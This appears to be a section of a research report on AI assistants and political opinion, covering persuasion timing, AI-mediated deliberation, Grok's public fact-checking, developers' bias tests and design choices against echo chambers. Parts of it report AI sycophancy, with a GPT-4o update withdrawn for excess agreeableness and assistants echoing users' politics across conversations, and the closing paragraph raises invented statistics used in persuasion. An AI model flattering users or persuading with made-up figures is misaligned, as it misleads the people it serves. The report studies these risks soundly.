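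No published experiment appears to have compared the effect of giving people the same opposing argument before they state a position to an AI assistant, immediately afterwards, or after the assistant has agreed with them. In the experiments on conspiracy theories and political persuasion, participants stated their position first, and the AI then argued against it or for an assigned stance. These experiments show that immediate disagreement can persuade people, but not whether disagreeing at another time would persuade them more.

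A few studies come close:

- **Small talk first.** *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) found the most attitude change when friendly conversation came before the persuasion and a second AI agent was also persuaded. The topic was eating habits, and the small talk was additional content.
- **Listening first.** Hackenburg and colleagues included a strategy based on deep canvassing, in which the persuader first asks about the other person's experiences and listens without judgement. It did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive, possibly because it left less room for facts.
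- **Small commitments first.** *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested a strategy that leads people from shared values to a stated intention and then to a pledge. The steps have a fixed order, but nobody received them in a different one.

There is also little evidence that people accept criticism more easily when an assistant agrees with them first. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that flattery helped in this way. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations about feminism, found that sycophancy did not make the model more persuasive. But neither study varied when the agreement came.

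A direct test would use prepared arguments and randomly assign people to one of the three times. Researchers could ask for people's opinions after every message, as the experiment in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) does, but they couldn't ask the first group until the opposing case had appeared. They would have to get that group's starting opinions from a survey some weeks before, because asking on the day would make people state a position. By the earlier calculation for news articles, about 315 people per group could be enough, far fewer than in the existing persuasion trials.

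### Mediating between people

An assistant can also draft shared statements for a group of people who disagree. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it in the UK with more than 5,000 people. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The group criticises the leading statement, and the system revises it.

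Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators more than 56% of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). AI mediation resembles bridging-based ranking, except that the system writes text that both sides might approve of instead of searching for it. People can approve of a statement without changing their minds. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that "common ground" can mean propositions people accept for the sake of a discussion without believing them.

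Later work uses AI at other stages of deliberation. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some people thought through an issue with an AI before discussing it with their group. The gap between the most extreme opinions in these groups shrank by 0.56 points during the discussion, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 in the other two conditions. The AI's users did not shift further in any one direction overall, which suggests that the AI didn't steer them. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This saves time, but people who never hear the discussion have little opportunity to change their views in response.

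### Assistants that answer in public

On X, users can tag xAI's assistant Grok in a thread, and it replies publicly. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analysed 169,137 such requests from March to May 2025. More than half asked for information or for a check on a claim, and 38% of the exchanges concerned politics. Most replies reached few people besides the user who asked, and 76.8% of users tagged Grok only once. Grok usually answered before any Community Note appeared. AI systems now write some of those notes too.

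*@Grok Is This True?* found that fact-checking requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, on X between February and September 2025. Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only about 54% of the time, though the professionals agreed with one another only 64% of the time. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. If people choose assistants by party, a slant could be shared within each party rather than across the whole population, and the parties' beliefs could diverge even if no assistant flattered its users.

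A public reply from Grok also brings an outside perspective into a thread, but the user who tags Grok decides when. She may do so to win an argument rather than to hear the other side.

### What developers promise and measure

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, rules out flattery and steering users towards the model's own agenda. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and should generally not volunteer political opinions. Both documents describe intentions, so they are not evidence of how the models behave.

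The companies also publish tests of political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of it. A month later Anthropic released a test that makes the same request from a left-wing and a right-wing point of view and compares the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as even-handed in 94% of pairs. The test scores single replies to single prompts, so it would not detect an assistant that starts out balanced and gradually comes to agree with the user.

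Memory could carry that agreement into later conversations. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past chats unless the user turns the feature off. That month, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it had made the model too agreeable. The company later said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly ChatGPT and Grok begin to echo a user's politics and whether this continues in later conversations on unrelated subjects.

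### Design choices and the user's autonomy

Several design choices might reduce the risk of private echo chambers, but researchers have tested only some of them.

| Design choice | Tested on people? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Argue against the user's view | Yes | Opinions became less extreme and less certain |
| Give the opposing case before the user states a position | No | – |
| Tell the user that the assistant aims to change her mind | Yes, for conspiracy theories | No detectable loss of effect |
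| Ask for consent before giving the opposing case | No | – |
| Keep political views out of memory | No | – |

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a study of 83 people, 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed, compared with 31% for a balanced one. But 33% also changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always agreed, so some of the changes probably had little to do with opposing arguments. Users who think an assistant that disagrees with them is biased may also switch to another.

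Consent is harder to study than disclosure because everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and was paid. In ordinary use, the people who accept an offer to hear opposing views may be those who need them least, as with feeds that users choose for themselves.

One objection to this is that an assistant should answer people's questions without trying to improve them as people. Someone who wants help writing a letter against the fuel tax, for example, has not asked for a debate. The objection applies to groups too. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, since a discussion can succeed without ending in agreement.

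One reply is that every answer has some influence. The Yale study suggests that even an accurate summary can change opinions, so an assistant that never mentions the opposing case also shapes what its users believe. This justifies giving people relevant information they lack, but not choosing what opinions they should end up with. The same limit applies to a planned feed. An assistant could answer the question first, then mention that there is a serious case on the other side and let the user decide whether to hear it.

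Disclosure makes that approach more practical, because persuasion seems to work even when people know its purpose. But disclosure cannot protect users from false claims they don't recognise as false. A woman who agrees to hear the best arguments for the fuel tax has not agreed to be given invented statistics, and she may be unable to tell them from real ones.
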